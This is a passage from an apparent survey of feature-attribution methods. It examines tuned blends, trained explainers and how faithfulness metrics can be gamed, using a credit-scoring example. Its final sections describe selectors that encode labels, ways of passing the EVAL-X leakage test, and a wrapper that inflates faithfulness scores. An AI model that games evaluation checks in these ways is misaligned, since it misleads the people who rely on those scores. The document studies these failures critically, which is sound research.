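| Weight on Shapley | Attribution to A and to B | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5.33 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 2.00 |
| 2/3 | 2.67 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.67 |

The best blend has a third less infidelity than the Shapley vector, but its predictions are off by 1.33 on every removal. It predicts a fall of 2.67 when one factor is removed and 5.33 when both are. An applicant checking for one mistaken entry would be better off with single removal, which is exact when either A or B is removed alone. The blend also loses completeness, since its attributions add up to 10.83 instead of 9.5.

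The result depends on the mix of perturbations. Testing only single removals makes $w = 0$ best, and testing only the pair makes $w = 1$ best. If a share $p$ of the tests removes both factors and the rest remove A or B equally often, the best weight is $w = 4p/(1+3p)$. This also determines which two reasons the bank would give for the refusal:

| Share of tests removing both | Best weight on Shapley | Two highest factors |
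|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | Below 1/2 | Short history, high utilisation |
| 20% to 43% | 1/2 to 3/4 | Delinquency, then short history and utilisation tied |
| Above 43% | Above 3/4 | Delinquency, inquiries |

The choice of perturbations therefore determines the explanation, even though the model, the applicant and the metric stay the same. Retesting the weight on new perturbations from the same distribution would not reveal the problem, because the same weight would score best again.

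### Optimised weights for each prediction

In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) combine many attribution methods into a weighted average, with separate weights for each prediction. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. They are chosen to minimise infidelity, sensitivity (how much the attribution changes when the input changes slightly), or the sum of the two. Each objective is a quadratic function of the weights with a single minimum, which standard software finds quickly.

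They prove two results. For infidelity, the first is

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi^{\omega}) = \sum_i \omega_i\,\mathrm{INFD}(\phi^i) - \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\sum_i \omega_i\big(I^\top(\phi^i - \phi^{\omega})\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\phi^i$ are the original attributions, $\omega_i$ their weights and $\phi^{\omega}$ the blend. The last term measures how much the originals' predictions differ from the blend's. At $w = 2/3$ in the credit model, the weighted average of the two infidelities is 3.56 and the difference term is 1.78, which leaves 1.78.

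A blend's infidelity is therefore never higher than the weighted average of its components' infidelities, but it can be higher than that of the best component. At $w = 0.1$, the credit blend's infidelity is 4.35, compared with 2.67 for the Shapley vector. Optimising the weights avoids this on the perturbations used to choose them, because all the weight can go on the best component.

The second result concerns new perturbations. If the developer chooses weights for $k$ methods from $m$ sampled perturbations, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the blend's score falls short of the best possible blend's by at most

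$$C\sqrt{\frac{4\ln(16k/\delta)}{m}} .$$

The bound shrinks as $m$ grows, but it is loose. $C$ is at least five times the largest squared error any of the methods can make. With seven methods and 95% confidence, the bound is larger than that error until $m$ reaches about 770. Decker and colleagues use 50 perturbations, which is too few for the bound to guarantee anything useful, so their experiments are better evidence.

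They explained each classifier's predictions on 500 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they chose the weights using 50 perturbations and tested them on 200 new ones. Each perturbation replaced a random fifth of the image with a blurred version. The table gives infidelity, where lower is better.

| Classifier | Best single method | Equal average | Optimised blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
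| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Swin-T | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The optimised blend reduced infidelity by 7% to 13% compared with the best single method, while the equal average never beat that method. Part of the gain may come from choosing the weights separately for each photograph. Most methods' weights varied across almost the whole range from 0 to 1 between photographs, whereas the single-method results use the same method for every photograph. A fairer comparison would use the same 50 perturbations to pick the best single method for each photograph, but the paper doesn't report one.

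### Whether the gains carry over

The blend still outperformed the best single methods when the replacement value changed. On ResNet18, Decker and colleagues chose the weights using blurred replacements, then tested the blend with zeros and with the image's mean. Its infidelity was 2.82 with zeros and 2.78 with the mean, compared with 3.14 and 3.10 for the best single methods. This is stronger evidence for the improvement than a test with new blurred perturbations would give.

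The results were mixed on a deletion test that replaces removed pixels with estimates from neighbouring pixels. The table gives the average change in the classifier's confidence as the test removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels, starting with the highest-ranked. A more negative number is better.

| Attribution on ResNet18 | Average change |
|---|---|
| Blend optimised for low sensitivity | −10.37 |
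| Blend optimised for both | −10.25 |
| VarGrad | −9.84 |
| Guided backpropagation | −9.77 |
| Equal average | −9.57 |
| Blend optimised for infidelity | −9.50 |

The blend that Decker and colleagues optimised for faithfulness did worse on this second faithfulness test than the equal average and two of the methods it combines. It was ahead of the equal average until 40% of the pixels had been removed, but their main results only cover removal of up to 30%. They correctly conclude that one of their blends improves this metric too, but a developer would have had to know which one to choose. The blend optimised for infidelity was also more sensitive to input noise than the equal average on four of five classifiers.

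The method also discards information before combining the attributions. It takes the absolute value of each one and divides by the largest, so that all attribution methods share a scale from 0 to 1. This may be enough to locate the important part of a photograph, but a bank could not use it to explain a loan decision. Long employment might lower an applicant's predicted risk, but without the sign of its attribution, it would look like a reason to refuse her.

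*MESD* (2026), which compares the quality of explanations across demographic groups, keeps the signs and divides each attribution by its total size before weighting it. Even this can create disagreement: Shapley and single removal both give delinquency a credit of 3, but rescaling changes it to 0.32 for Shapley and 0.22 for single removal. Attributions that already share a unit, such as log-odds, are better left unscaled. Methods that use different units do need a common scale. When some methods give one value per feature for the whole dataset and others give one per record, the record-level methods would also dominate a sum because they contribute more numbers. *WISCA* (2025) therefore divides their values by the number of records.

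### Later ways of combining explanations

In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) combine feature rankings to avoid differences in scale between attribution methods. They score LIME, SHAP and Anchor (a method that finds simple rules for a prediction) on faithfulness, stability and complexity, and turn the scores into a weight for each method. Each method then contributes its weight times $1/r^2$ to the combined score of the feature it ranks in position $r$. They tested this with random forests on three credit and two medical datasets.

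The main aim was only that the combined ranking should not come last on any metric. It often achieved this, but not on the credit dataset PAKDD2010. There, under one of the two weighting rules, it had the worst average position for faithfulness, at 3.1 out of 4, compared with 2.2 for SHAP. SHAP alone was the most stable on all five datasets. The same metrics were used to set the weights and evaluate the result, and each comparison used only five or ten records.

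The combined ranking did best on complexity, which is the least informative of the three metrics. The complexity formula uses only the set of positions in a ranking, so two rankings of the same features can get different scores only if at least one has ties.

*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) averages attributions for a nearest-neighbour model, a random forest and a neural network. The average may help a scientist who wants to know which features several models rely on, but for the refused applicant it has the same drawback as the average over retrained models that Caraker and colleagues recommend, because only one model refused her. *DeepFaith* (2025) instead uses several faithfulness metrics to train a new explainer.

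### When the use justifies tuning

Increasing the number of steps or samples to reduce numerical error needs no justification beyond the extra computing time. Decker and colleagues took about one second per photograph to choose weights by infidelity, but 8 to 37 seconds to choose them by sensitivity, because they had to run every method on every noisy copy.

Blending methods that measure different things needs a stronger reason. An applicant checking one entry at a time can use single removal, and a lender dividing the total among factors can use Shapley values, but neither has any use for a blend of the two.

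An intermediate weight could suit a branch office that wants to forecast how corrections will change customers' scores, using stored attributions without access to the model. Suppose the bank's records show that 80% of the relevant corrections affect short history or utilisation alone, split equally between them, and 20% affect both. The best weight is then 1/2, which gives the blend an infidelity of 1.6, half that of either original vector. The bank can defend the perturbations because they match the corrections the office will handle. But if the bank can store a note that correcting either factor or both lowers the score by 4, it has no reason to blend, because the note is exact.

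Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting the specification of a faithfulness test together with its justification. For the branch office, the bank would state how often each kind of correction occurs and where it got those figures. It would also need to report how it arrived at the explanation:

- the methods and settings it tried, including those it rejected;
- the objective, with the weight and observed range of each part;
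- which inputs and perturbations it used for the search and which for confirmation;
- the results for the default and for each ingredient, including tests on which the tuned version did worse;
- any change to the signs or scale of the attributions, and any property lost in blending.

In this case, the attributions would be 3 for short history, 3 for utilisation, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. They add up to 11.5, so the office must not present them as shares of the applicant's 9.5 points. If the bank chose new weights for every customer, it would also have to report how much the weights varied, because two people with similar records could receive explanations from different mixtures of methods.

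## Training an explainer to meet an objective

Tuning and blending can only select or mix attributions that existing methods compute. A developer can also train a network, called an explainer, to produce attributions, using a test score or success at a task as the training signal. The model being explained stays fixed. For each training input $x$, the explainer $g_\theta$ outputs one number per feature. A loss function measures how far those numbers are from meeting the objective, and gradient descent adjusts the explainer's weights $\theta$. After training, a single forward pass through the explainer gives the attribution for a new input.

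### Imitating a slower method

The simplest objective is to match attributions that a slower method has already computed. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) builds such an explainer for text classifiers. It first uses sampling to estimate Shapley values for the words in each training text, which takes many runs of the classifier. It then trains a BERT-based network to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and these estimates. The trained network estimates attributions for a new text from its words alone, without running the classifier.

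If the sampling errors average out to zero, the output that minimises the squared error is the exact Shapley value. The trained network can therefore be more accurate than the noisy estimates it learned from. But its outputs measure only what its training targets measure. Even a perfect imitator trained on Shapley values would give the refused applicant's short history (A) a value of 2, which would mislead anyone checking that entry for a mistake. If the training set paired her record with both her Shapley vector and her single-removal vector, the network would learn their average, which has the same drawbacks as any other blend.

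A low training error should also be compared with a baseline. *GRAIL* (2026) attributes predictions about time series using a network trained with the FastSHAP objective, which fits Shapley values without computing them first. By mean runtime, the network was 33 to 257 times as fast as the exact calculation. But an early design couldn't distinguish positions in the series and learned only to output the average target. Developers should therefore check that an explainer does better than one that gives every input the same average attribution.

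Training an explainer saves time overall only if people request enough explanations. In *Learn to Rank* (2026), training an explainer for one image classifier took about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors. Including training, the explainer took less total time than the slowest alternative after about 1,200 explanations, and less than a faster alternative after about 19,000. The refused applicant's exact Shapley values take only sixteen evaluations of the credit formula, so a bank with that model has no reason to train an explainer to approximate them.

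### One objective for ten metrics

*DeepFaith* argues that a single attribution can be optimal on ten faithfulness metrics at once. It trains a network to approximate that attribution, which is a more ambitious goal than imitation.

Four of the metrics use the size of the attributions. Like the faithfulness correlation, which is one of them, they compare the summed attributions of feature subsets $I_1, \dots, I_N$ with the effects of removing those subsets:

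$$\tau\Big[\Big(\sum_{j\in I_i} \phi_j\Big)_{i=1}^{N},\ \big(\Delta(I_i)\big)_{i=1}^{N}\Big].$$

Here $\tau$ is a measure of correlation and $\Delta(I)$ is the change in the model's output when the features in $I$ are removed. The metrics differ in how they choose the subsets. One is called infidelity, but in this form it is a correlation and ignores the scale of the attributions. The other six, which include deletion and insertion, use only the order of the features.

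The argument rests on the assumption that some attribution maximises $\tau$ for every input and every collection of subsets. By definition, this attribution is optimal on the first four metrics. The proof for the other six relies on comparing two subsets at a time. If the attributions in one subset have the larger sum, removing that subset must have at least as large an effect, because otherwise another attribution would correlate better on this pair. For any $k$, the $k$ features with the highest attributions have the largest sum of any $k$ features, so removing them must have the largest effect. The deletion curve therefore falls as fast as possible, and similar reasoning applies to insertion.

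The proof depends on an attribution that the paper assumes but never shows to exist, although the abstract says that the solution provides a ground truth "from a theoretical perspective". The credit model is a counterexample. Removing A alone lowers the score by 4 and removing delinquency (C) alone lowers it by 3, so the optimal attribution must give A more than C. High utilisation (B) must likewise get more than inquiries (D), since their single removals lower the score by 4 and 2.5. Adding the two inequalities gives

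$$\phi_A + \phi_B > \phi_C + \phi_D .$$

But removing C and D together lowers the score by 5.5, while removing A and B together lowers it by only 4, which requires

$$\phi_A + \phi_B < \phi_C + \phi_D .$$

No four numbers satisfy both. Switching from log-odds to probability wouldn't help, because it leaves the order of the falls unchanged.

The theorem's conclusion also fails here. The best deletion orders for the applicant are ACDB and BCDA, whereas the best insertion orders begin with C and D. No ranking is optimal on both metrics, so no training method could find one.

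The supposition holds for a purely additive score in which every feature pushes in the same direction, such as $3C + 2.5D$. The contributions then predict every fall in the score exactly. Interactions between features can make the supposition fail, and deep networks usually have many of them.

Once the developer fixes the subsets and how often each occurs, some attribution has the highest correlation, though it is only an approximation and may not be the best for each pair of subsets. If the developer weights all sixteen subsets of the applicant's factors equally, that attribution is the Shapley vector (or any positive multiple of it), with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for the single-removal vector. If each subset contains only one factor, the single-removal vector has a correlation of 1. An explainer trained this way can therefore be useful when the subsets match the changes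 people care about, but it can't replace the missing reference explanation.

### How the training works

*DeepFaith* builds its training set from existing methods, fourteen for images and eight for text and tables:

1. Run every method on each training input.
2. Where two attributions for the same input are very similar, keep only the one that comes first in the list. The similarity threshold is between 0.60 and 0.93, depending on the task.
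3. Score the remaining attributions on all ten metrics. For each metric, set a cut-off near the bottom, between the 13th and 22nd percentile.
4. Keep an attribution only if it clears all ten cut-offs.

If all fourteen attributions of an image pass the second step, the third step removes about the two worst on each metric. The filter therefore excludes attributions that score very badly on any metric, but it can keep one that is mediocre on all of them.

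The explainer then trains with two losses. The pattern consistency loss rewards similarity to the attributions that passed the filter. An input can have several, so the network learns a compromise between them. The local correlation loss is minus the correlation given above, computed on sampled subsets. The total is

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PC}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LC}} ,$$

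with $\alpha$ starting near 1 and falling towards 0, so the explainer first learns to imitate and then tries to improve on what it imitated.

Training worked best with both losses. For a classifier of retinal scans, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.356 with both losses, 0.463 with imitation alone and 0.830 with the correlation loss alone. One difficulty with the correlation loss may be that each correlation for an image used only ten sampled subsets of its 196 patches, which gives an untrained network a very noisy signal.

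The explainer's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so it can't represent a factor that counts in an applicant's favour. Readers also can't interpret them as changes in log-odds.

### Results on twelve tasks

The experiments cover three image classifiers on each of two datasets, two text classifiers on each of two more, and one small network on each of two tables. For every task, the paper ranks each method on all ten metrics and averages the ranks. These are half of the results:

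| Task | *DeepFaith* | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans, DeiT | 3.4 | Kernel SHAP, 4.2 |
| Retinal scans, EfficientNet | 2.9 | Layer-wise relevance propagation, 4.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 3.3 | Layer-wise relevance propagation, 4.5 |
| Film reviews, Transformer | 2.1 | Occlusion, 3.6 |
| News topics, Transformer | 2.7 | Occlusion, 2.7 |
| Wholesale customers, small network | 1.8 | DeepLIFT, 2.3 |

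The trained explainer had the best average rank on ten tasks and tied for it on both news tasks. Its strength is that it rarely does badly. On retinal scans with DeiT, it ranked first among fifteen methods only on insertion. It was fifth on the faithfulness correlation, which closely resembles its training loss, and tenth on a related metric. This is respectable, but far from an attribution that is optimal on every metric.

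The comparison also favours the trained explainer. The same ten metrics were used to select its training examples and to evaluate it, so no metric was held out, although the test inputs were new. One of its losses also has the same form as four of the metrics. LIME and Kernel SHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, used only ten samples per input, far too few to estimate reliable values for 196 patches.

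Some of the reported numbers need checking. On a table of health records, all eight existing methods have the same deletion score, 0.875, compared with 0.031 for the trained explainer. The paper's explanation is that perturbation procedures are too complex for such a simple model, but the plain gradient doesn't perturb anything. The eight methods' insertion scores differ, so the identical deletion scores seem more likely to come from a fault in the test than from eight equally bad explainers. Where the appendix should give detailed results for ImageNet with DeiT, it repeats those for retinal scans with EfficientNet, so readers can't verify the average rank.

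The trained explainer took 3.1 milliseconds to explain one ImageNet prediction by DeiT, compared with 95 for Integrated Gradients and 121 for LIME. It was only slightly faster than the quickest existing methods, such as multiplying the input by its gradient, which took 3.8 milliseconds. At the reported speeds, the preparatory step of running the fourteen methods on 20,000 ImageNet photographs would take about 24 hours on one processor, before any scoring or training. Score-CAM alone accounts for about 20 of those hours.

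### Training an explainer to teach

In the student test, an explainer scores well if its attributions for one model help a second model learn to imitate the first. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso et al., 2022) turns this score into a training objective called Scaffold-Maximizing Training. The method uses a fixed teacher $T$, an explainer $E_\psi$ that produces attributions for the teacher, a student $S_\theta$, and the student's own explainer $E_S$, which learns along with the student.

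Each round has an inner and an outer update:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\big[L_{\mathrm{sim}}(S_\theta, T) + \beta\,L_{\mathrm{expl}}(E_S, E_\psi)\big],$$

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \eta'\,\nabla_\psi\,L_{\mathrm{sim}}(S_{\theta'}, T).$$

In the inner update, the student learns to match both the teacher's outputs and its attributions, with $\beta$ setting the weight on the attributions. The outer update uses a loss that measures how well the updated student predicts the teacher's outputs on other inputs, without attributions. The explainer's weights $\psi$ affect this loss only through the student's update, so computing their gradient requires differentiating through that update.

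Training a student to completion for every adjustment of the explainer would take too much computation, so Fernandes and colleagues consider only the student's next training step and never restart the student. The explainer therefore learns which attributions help the student at its current stage, and these may differ from those that would help it most over a full course of training.

The explainer is small. A transformer contains many attention heads, each of which spreads weight over the words or image patches, and the explainer learns how much to count each head. For film reviews, it learned only 48 numbers. A function called sparsemax converts these numbers to head weights, setting many of the weights to exactly zero. The choice of sparsemax was critical. On a translation task, the median correlation between student and teacher was 0.863 with sparsemax but 0.744 with the more common softmax,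 lower than the 0.772 for students that had no explanations.

The table gives the median percentage of predictions on which student and teacher agreed, over five students.

| Attributions | Film reviews, 500 examples | Film reviews, 2,000 examples | Images, 2,250 examples | Images, 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 84.8 | 81.2 | 85.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 83.0 | 84.2 | 80.2 | 85.0 |
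| Attention, equal average of heads | 83.0 | 90.1 | 82.5 | 85.9 |
| Attention, learned weights | 91.5 | 92.8 | 83.1 | 86.0 |

The gain on film reviews was large, especially with 500 examples. On images, the learned weights were hardly better than an equal average once the student had 9,000 examples. When students had to predict translation quality, the size of the gradient did slightly better than the learned weights with the largest training set. Fernandes and colleagues attribute this to variation in the students' training samples.

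Two features of the design probably enlarge the advantage. Every student's explanations came from its attention, which makes attention-based attributions easier to match than gradients. The researchers also trained the explainer's weights alongside the student they then assessed. A stronger test would freeze the explainer and train a new student of a different design to check whether the advantage carries over. The paper uses the same symbol for the examples that update the explainer and those that measure final agreement, but anyone repeating the experiment should keep the two sets separate.

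Fernandes and colleagues also asked three volunteers to rank four attributions of image classifications by how closely they matched the volunteers' own reasons for a similar decision. The learned weights ranked first, ahead of the equal average, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input. On film reviews, the learned weights also agreed better with words that annotators had marked, scoring 0.73 out of 1 against 0.68 for the equal average. The best single head, chosen using human labels, scored 0.75. The learned weights were therefore more plausible than the equal average in both tests, even though their objective contained no human judgements, but these results don't show that the teacher used the highlighted evidence.

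Later work gives reasons for caution about using the student to judge explanations. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark of explanations for language models, repeats the warning that an explainer could copy the model's weights, though the head weights that Fernandes and colleagues train can't carry that much information. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared students trained on explanations with judges that read them when making a prediction. For attributions written as template sentences, the improvements under the two methods were weakly or negatively correlated, so an explainer trained to help one kind of user may not help another. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that language models acting as the user can bypass the explanations altogether. If such a model predicts well without using the attribution, its success provides no training signal for the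 explainer.

### Training on what is sufficient

The third objective concerns the evidence in a single image. In *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026) define a metric and then train an explainer with a loss based on it.

The metric, Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI), uses a threshold to divide a heatmap into important and unimportant regions. It then averages two differences. The first is the classifier's accuracy when given only the important region minus its accuracy when given only the rest. The second is the same comparison, made while gradually revealing or hiding the important region. MSI then subtracts the share of the image that the important region covers. In one example, two heatmaps had nearly identical insertion and deletion scores, but the one covering 25% of the image had an MSI score of 0.617, while the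 one covering 89% scored −0.019.

The explainer, called LAX, is a small network attached to a frozen image classifier:

1. The classifier converts the image into internal features.
2. LAX turns these features into a coarse heatmap, usually 8 by 8, with values between 0 and 1.
3. The heatmap, enlarged to the size of the image, multiplies the pixels, so that low values darken them.
4. The frozen classifier predicts the class of the darkened image.
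5. Training adjusts LAX to minimise

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(y, \hat y) + \lambda\,L_{\mathrm{entropy}}(M).$$

The first term is the usual classification loss for the true label $y$ and the new prediction $\hat y$. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is lower when the heatmap $M$ concentrates on a few places.

Singh and colleagues describe this loss as a differentiable approximation of their metric, MSI, but it rewards only sufficiency, not necessity. MSI penalises a heatmap if the classifier can still succeed using the region left out, whereas the loss never tests that region. Suppose the bank refuses scores above 4. Delinquency and inquiries ({C, D}) alone give 5.5, enough for a refusal, while short history and high utilisation alone give 4, which the bank approves. If the bank lowered the cut-off to 3.5, either pair would be enough for a refusal. The first difference in MSI for {C, D} would then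 drop from 1 to 0, but a loss that checks only the retained factors would still treat {C, D} as a success.

The entropy term doesn't directly limit the size of the region either. A heatmap that marks every place equally has the same entropy as one that marks nothing. Singh and colleagues control the size indirectly by watching the average heatmap value when they choose $\lambda$.

Using the true label creates a separate problem when the classifier is wrong. Suppose the bank refused an applicant whose true label is repayment. Hiding the factors that led to her refusal would lower the loss, because the model would then predict repayment. The resulting explanation would be for an approval she never received. Training on the frozen model's prediction instead would avoid this.

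The table compares LAX with Grad-CAM, a standard heatmap method, on digits against cluttered backgrounds, photographs of birds, and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. It uses the versions of insertion and deletion that add or remove a fixed percentage of pixels at each step.

| Data | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | MSI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
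| Digits | Grad-CAM | 0.816 | 0.198 | 0.091 |
| | LAX | 0.906 | 0.162 | 0.582 |
| Birds | Grad-CAM | 0.768 | 0.284 | −0.019 |
| | LAX | 0.772 | 0.317 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10 | Grad-CAM | 0.668 | 0.339 | −0.225 |
| | LAX | 0.735 | 0.423 | 0.007 |

LAX scores better on insertion and MSI for all three datasets but worse on deletion for birds and CIFAR-10. Singh and colleagues explain the CIFAR-10 result by noting that many of those images contain several regions that are each enough for a correct prediction. That is plausible, but a loss that never penalises evidence left outside the heatmap would produce the same pattern. Retraining LAX with such a penalty would help separate the two explanations.

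On CIFAR-10, LAX's lead in MSI comes entirely from the area penalty. Before the penalty, Grad-CAM scored 0.374 and LAX 0.345. At the shared threshold of 0.4, Grad-CAM's important region covered 60% of the image and LAX's covered 34%. Different methods spread their heatmap values differently between 0 and 1, so a shared threshold can favour one of them. Singh and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold that maximises MSI for a given model and dataset. A fairer comparison would choose it separately for each method and on separate images. The results for birds are stronger evidence for LAX, because the two methods covered almost the same area and LAX scored 0.445 before the penalty, compared with 0.244 for Grad-CAM.

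The experiments compare LAX with Grad-CAM and five other heatmap methods, but not with random regions of the same size and shape. Without that control, it is hard to tell how much of LAX's advantage comes from finding the evidence and how much from producing compact regions.

### Comparing the objectives

| | *DeepFaith* | Scaffold-Maximizing Training | LAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the training rewards | Resemblance to filtered attributions, then correlation with the effects of removal | A student's agreement with the model | Correct predictions from a darkened image, with a concentrated heatmap |
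| Main training cost | Running and scoring many existing methods | Training a student and differentiating through its updates | Passing every image through the model twice, with gradients |
| What it needs for a new input | The input | The input and the model's attention | The input and the model's internal features |

The choice among these methods should depend on the intended use. A lender that wants to predict the effect of removing factors needs an objective like the local correlation loss. It also needs subsets that match the expected corrections, and outputs that keep their signs and units. Scaffold-Maximizing Training suits a developer who wants to teach another model or, if studies with people support it, new employees. LAX suits someone who wants to find a small part of an image that is enough for the prediction, as long as they don't conclude that the rest was irrelevant.

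The explainers also respond differently when the developer updates the model. Suppose the bank reduces the coefficient of delinquency from 3 to 1. The applicant's Shapley vector becomes (2, 2, 1, 2.5), but an explainer that receives only her application will still rank delinquency first. The two explainers that read the model's internal values can react to some updates, but their new attributions may be wrong because they were trained on the old values. Neither the attention weights nor the internal features depend on the final classification layer, so if the developer retrains only that layer, the decisions can change while both explainers return the same attributions.

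For the same reason, all three would appear to fail a check that randomises the model's last layer. A fair version of the check would train a new explainer for the randomised model and compare its attributions with those of the original explainer.

A bank that deploys a trained explainer should record which version of the model it was trained for. After every update, the bank can remove features from a fixed sample of applications, measure the changes in score, and check whether the explainer still predicts them as well as before. For the refused applicant, removing delinquency would now lower the score by 1 instead of 3, so the bank could tell from this query alone that the explainer was out of date. Retraining restores the match but requires more computation, which only the explanations issued before the next update can offset. If the bank changes its model every month, those are one month's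 explanations.

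## When a better score does not mean a more faithful attribution

A developer who tunes an attribution method or trains an explainer makes a test score her target, and a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target (Goodhart's law). If nobody has tuned an attribution, a good deletion score is some evidence that the method found features the model relies on. But a search for the best deletion score will also find attributions that score well for other reasons.

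Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, found signs that a better score does not always mean a better explanation. They studied systems submitted to the leaderboard for HotpotQA, where systems answer questions from Wikipedia extracts and list the sentences that support each answer. The leaderboard compares those sentences with ones that annotators chose. The automatic scores correlated poorly with people's ratings and became less informative the more researchers used them.

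That study concerns how good explanations seem to people, but faithfulness scores can also rise without any gain in faithfulness. This can happen because the ranking exploits how the metric is calculated, the explanation encodes the answer, or the developer has changed the model.

### A ranking tuned to the deletion curve

Suppose the bank picks the ranking of the refused applicant's factors that scores best on the deletion curve. Searching all 24 orders again gives short history (A), delinquency (C), inquiries (D), high utilisation (B). This ranking puts short history first and high utilisation last, even though the credit formula treats them identically.

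The search leaves B until the end because removing it has no effect once A is gone. The order B, C, D, A has the same mean, so only the search's tie-breaking determines whether A or B comes first. If A and B had to stay next to each other, the best mean would be 4.0, which the Shapley order already achieves. The whole improvement from 4.0 to 3.5 therefore comes from separating two factors that the model doesn't distinguish.

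| Order | Deletion mean (lower is better) | Insertion mean (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned: A, C, D, B | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Shapley: C, D, A, B | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Average of all orders | 4.08 | 4.08 |

On the insertion curve, the tuned order does worse than the average order.

The tuned order would be the right one to follow if the bank were going to correct all four entries in turn and wanted the score to fall as early as possible. But it would mislead the applicant if she read it as a ranking of importance. If her utilisation were the mistaken entry, she would check it last, although correcting it would lower her score by more than correcting delinquency or inquiries.

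### Explanations that encode the answer

In networks like the one that rates beers, a predictor receives only the features that a selector picks. If the developer trains the two together, the selector's choice can become a code for the answer. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a selector that picks a full stop whenever the prediction is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. The predictor can then be right every time using only a punctuation mark, which tells a reader nothing about the film.

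Leakage can also hide a feature that matters. *Hide&Seek* (2026) describes how this happens when a decision has branches. Suppose a bank judges existing customers by delinquency and new ones by inquiries. Customer status determines which rule applies, but the selector can leave it out because the choice of delinquency or inquiries already reveals the status. Training usually penalises long explanations, so it favours this omission.

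*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) turns this into a definition. A selector has label leakage if knowing that it chose the features $S$ changes the probability of the label $y$, beyond what their values $x_S$ reveal:

$$p(y \mid x_S,\ \text{selector chose } S) \neq p(y \mid x_S).$$

Suppose the bank refuses half of the applicants with recent inquiries. If a selector displays "recent inquiries" only when the bank has refused, seeing that entry raises the probability of refusal from 50% to 100%. Leaking the decision this way is harmless in a refusal notice, which lists only adverse factors, but it matters when a tester treats being able to predict the output from the selected features as evidence that the explainer chose well.

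Post-hoc attributions can also leak the label. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that if an explainer uses the true label, its top features can predict that label better than all the features together. For example, a loan applicant may have one factor that points to default and another that points equally strongly to repayment. The full record favors neither outcome, but an explainer given the label "repaid" will rank the default factor last. A tester who keeps only the top factor will then correctly predict repayment. Using the model's predicted label instead avoids leaking the true label, but the attribution may then leak the prediction, and it can still omit features that count against that prediction.

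In 2021, Jethani and colleagues proposed a test called EVAL-X to catch such codes. It trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked inputs with their true labels, then measures how accurately the evaluator predicts the label from the explanation alone. The evaluator has never learned the code, so a lone full stop should give it little information about the label.

Hsia and colleagues got past this test in two ways on film reviews. They counted an explanation as caught if the evaluator's accuracy was more than 10% below the original model's, which was 92.5%. The simpler method uses the training data to find words typical of positive and negative reviews, then highlights the words in the review that best match the model's predicted label. It uses nothing else about the model. With one highlighted word, the evaluator's accuracy was 61.5%, so the test caught it. With ten words it was 83.7%,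 which passes, and with a hundred it was 92.4%. The other method trains several copies of the evaluator and searches for words that make them output the predicted label. It passed when it highlighted 50 or more words.

The simpler method highlights words like "superb", which are real evidence that a review is positive, unlike the full stop, which is an arbitrary code. But the method would highlight the same words for any model that made the same prediction. A good EVAL-X score therefore shows that the words support the label, not that the model used them.

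Later work has defined the fault more clearly but hasn't removed it. The 2024 definition separates leaks about the label from leaks about hidden features and doesn't depend on a particular evaluator. To apply it, however, a tester has to estimate $p(y \mid x_S)$ for many selections. If she uses a network like EVAL-X, a developer can tune explanations to that network too. *Hide&Seek* shows that two established selectors, L2X and INVASE, can still leak under broader conditions than researchers first described.

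### A wrapper that changes the model

Hsia and colleagues also raised faithfulness scores without changing the explanations. They trained a detector to recognise whether a text was a complete review, the highlighted words alone, or a review with the highlighted words missing. A wrapper around the original model then used the result:

- For a complete review, it returned the original model's output.
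- For highlighted words alone, it gave the label they had supported a probability of 1.
- For a review without its highlighted words, it gave that label a probability of 0.

The table shows results for film reviews with the top 10% of words highlighted. Lower sufficiency scores are better here, although Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign.

| Highlights | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
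|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

With the wrapper, random highlights scored better on both measures than any method without it. Comprehensiveness had more room to improve, because the original model was still 77.7% confident on average after the highlighted words were removed. Accuracy on complete reviews didn't change, but on two of the study's five datasets, accuracy on complete texts fell by up to 1.5 points, presumably because the detector mistook some of them for fragments.

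The metric measured the wrapped model correctly, since removing the highlighted words does lower the model's confidence. The mistake is to infer how the model treats complete reviews from how it treats fragments, which is valid only if it works the same way on both.

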